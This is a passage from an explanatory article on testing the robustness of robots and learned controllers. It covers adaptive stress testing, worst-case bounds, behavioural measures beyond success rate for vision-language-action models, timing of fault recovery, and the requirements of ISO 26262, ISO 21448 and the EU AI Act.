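The estimate is wrong if twisted cameras are more common than the engineers think. It also leaves out failures with other causes. If all 500 runs with a straight camera succeed, the failure rate for those robots could still be as high as 0.6% by the 3/*n* rule, 300 times the estimated rate from twisted cameras.

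*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system can fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test software that prevents aircraft collisions. At each step of a simulation, a search algorithm chooses the sensor errors and other disturbances. The algorithm gains points if the system fails or comes close to failing, and loses points for every unlikely disturbance. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures with disturbances that could plausibly occur.

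Suppose a robot's position readings have errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the robot hits a shelf after either one error of 10 centimetres or five errors in a row of 3 centimetres in the same direction. For normally distributed errors, the penalty is the sum of half the square of each error, measured in standard deviations. The single large error has a penalty of 5²/2 = 12.5, and the five small ones have a total penalty of 5 · 1.5²/2 = 5.6. The five small errors are therefore about 1,000 times as likely, so the algorithm would report them first.

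This result depends on the model of the errors. If a loose bracket adds the same 3 centimetres to every reading, the five errors are one event. If offsets varied between robots by the same 2 centimetres, the penalty would be only 1.1 points. A tester who treats the offset as new noise at every step will therefore greatly underestimate the probability of failure.

### The worst case found and the worst case possible

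A search can show that an outcome is possible, but it can't rule out a worse one. FADE stops after three rounds of changes fail to improve the best results. A much worse combination of parameters may still exist in a region the search never tried.

A mathematical proof can complement a search by setting an upper limit on how bad the worst case can be. The robot in the earlier example provably stays within 10 centimetres of its path if its sensor is accurate to within 2 centimetres. If a search using sensor errors of up to 2 centimetres finds a deviation of 7 centimetres, the worst case is between 7 and 10 centimetres. A longer search may raise the lower figure, and a sharper proof may reduce the upper one.

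For most neural networks no such proof exists, so testers have only the lower figure. Whether a company can say its system "survived all injected faults" depends on how the testers searched as well as on the system itself. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know which faults the testers tried, the size, direction and timing of those faults, and how many runs the search included.

### What to measure besides success

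Success rates don't measure how a robot behaves while completing its task. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, measured this behaviour in three vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks. They altered the camera view, the lighting, the arm's starting position and other conditions, and analysed only the runs in which the robot succeeded. In one of these runs, the robot dropped a bowl and picked it up again, and the benchmark still counted the run as a success.

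The table compares two models on one group of tasks with an altered camera view. The last three rows show how their successful runs changed compared with normal conditions. *Jerk* is how quickly the acceleration of the robot's hand changes.

| | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Average jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Total gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

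The two models look equally robust when judged by success rate alone. Across all models, tasks and altered conditions, behaviour tended to change more when success rates fell more, but the correlations were only moderate, at 0.40 to 0.56 for the measures that changed most.

The percentages compare each model with its own normal behaviour, so they don't show that π0.5 moved more roughly than VLANeXt in absolute terms. Leaving out the failed runs can also hide damage. If clumsy attempts succeed under good conditions but fail with a bad camera, the remaining successes look smoother than before. Higham and colleagues suggest this may be why some altered conditions made the successful runs more alike. Jerk also measures rough movement rather than injury.

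The more direct measurements of harm are how close the machine came to a person, how fast it was moving on contact, and how hard it pressed. Speed is especially important because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. A car that hits a barrier at 10 metres per second has four times the energy it would have at 5, although either run counts as one collision.

A test should also record the time of each event. Suppose a fault begins at 0 seconds, the robot leaves its safe set at 2 seconds, the monitor raises an alarm at 3, and the robot is back in the safe set at 5. The monitor detected the fault, but the robot spent 3 seconds in states where it could hurt someone. Similarly, ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, defines the *fault tolerant time interval* as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event when no safety mechanism acts. The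 system must detect the fault and reach a safe state in less time than that.

Tests need to measure recovery separately because the danger may outlast the fault. In the Qantas accident, the false angle was brief, but the computers were slow to return to the correct one. A tester who ends each run when the fault ends would miss such effects.

### What the standards and the law require

ISO 26262 recommends fault injection tests, most strongly for the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Under ISO 21448, which covers hazards in systems without faults, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers have to show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios, such as driving into a low sun, is acceptable, and search for unknown ones until there is enough evidence that the remaining risk is below a target.

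The developer sets and justifies that target, and the standard doesn't prescribe a number of test runs. With a target of one dangerous event in a million hours, the 3/*n* rule would require about 3 million hours of driving without any such event. Developers therefore combine driving with simulation and targeted searches. ISO published the standard in June 2022, and it is binding only where a contract or regulation requires it.

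Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both their own and those in their surroundings, and the article lists redundancy and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against measures and probability thresholds set in advance.

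These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as AI that serves as a safety component in electricity or water supply. The later date is for AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws, which would probably include an insulin pump with a learned controller. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.
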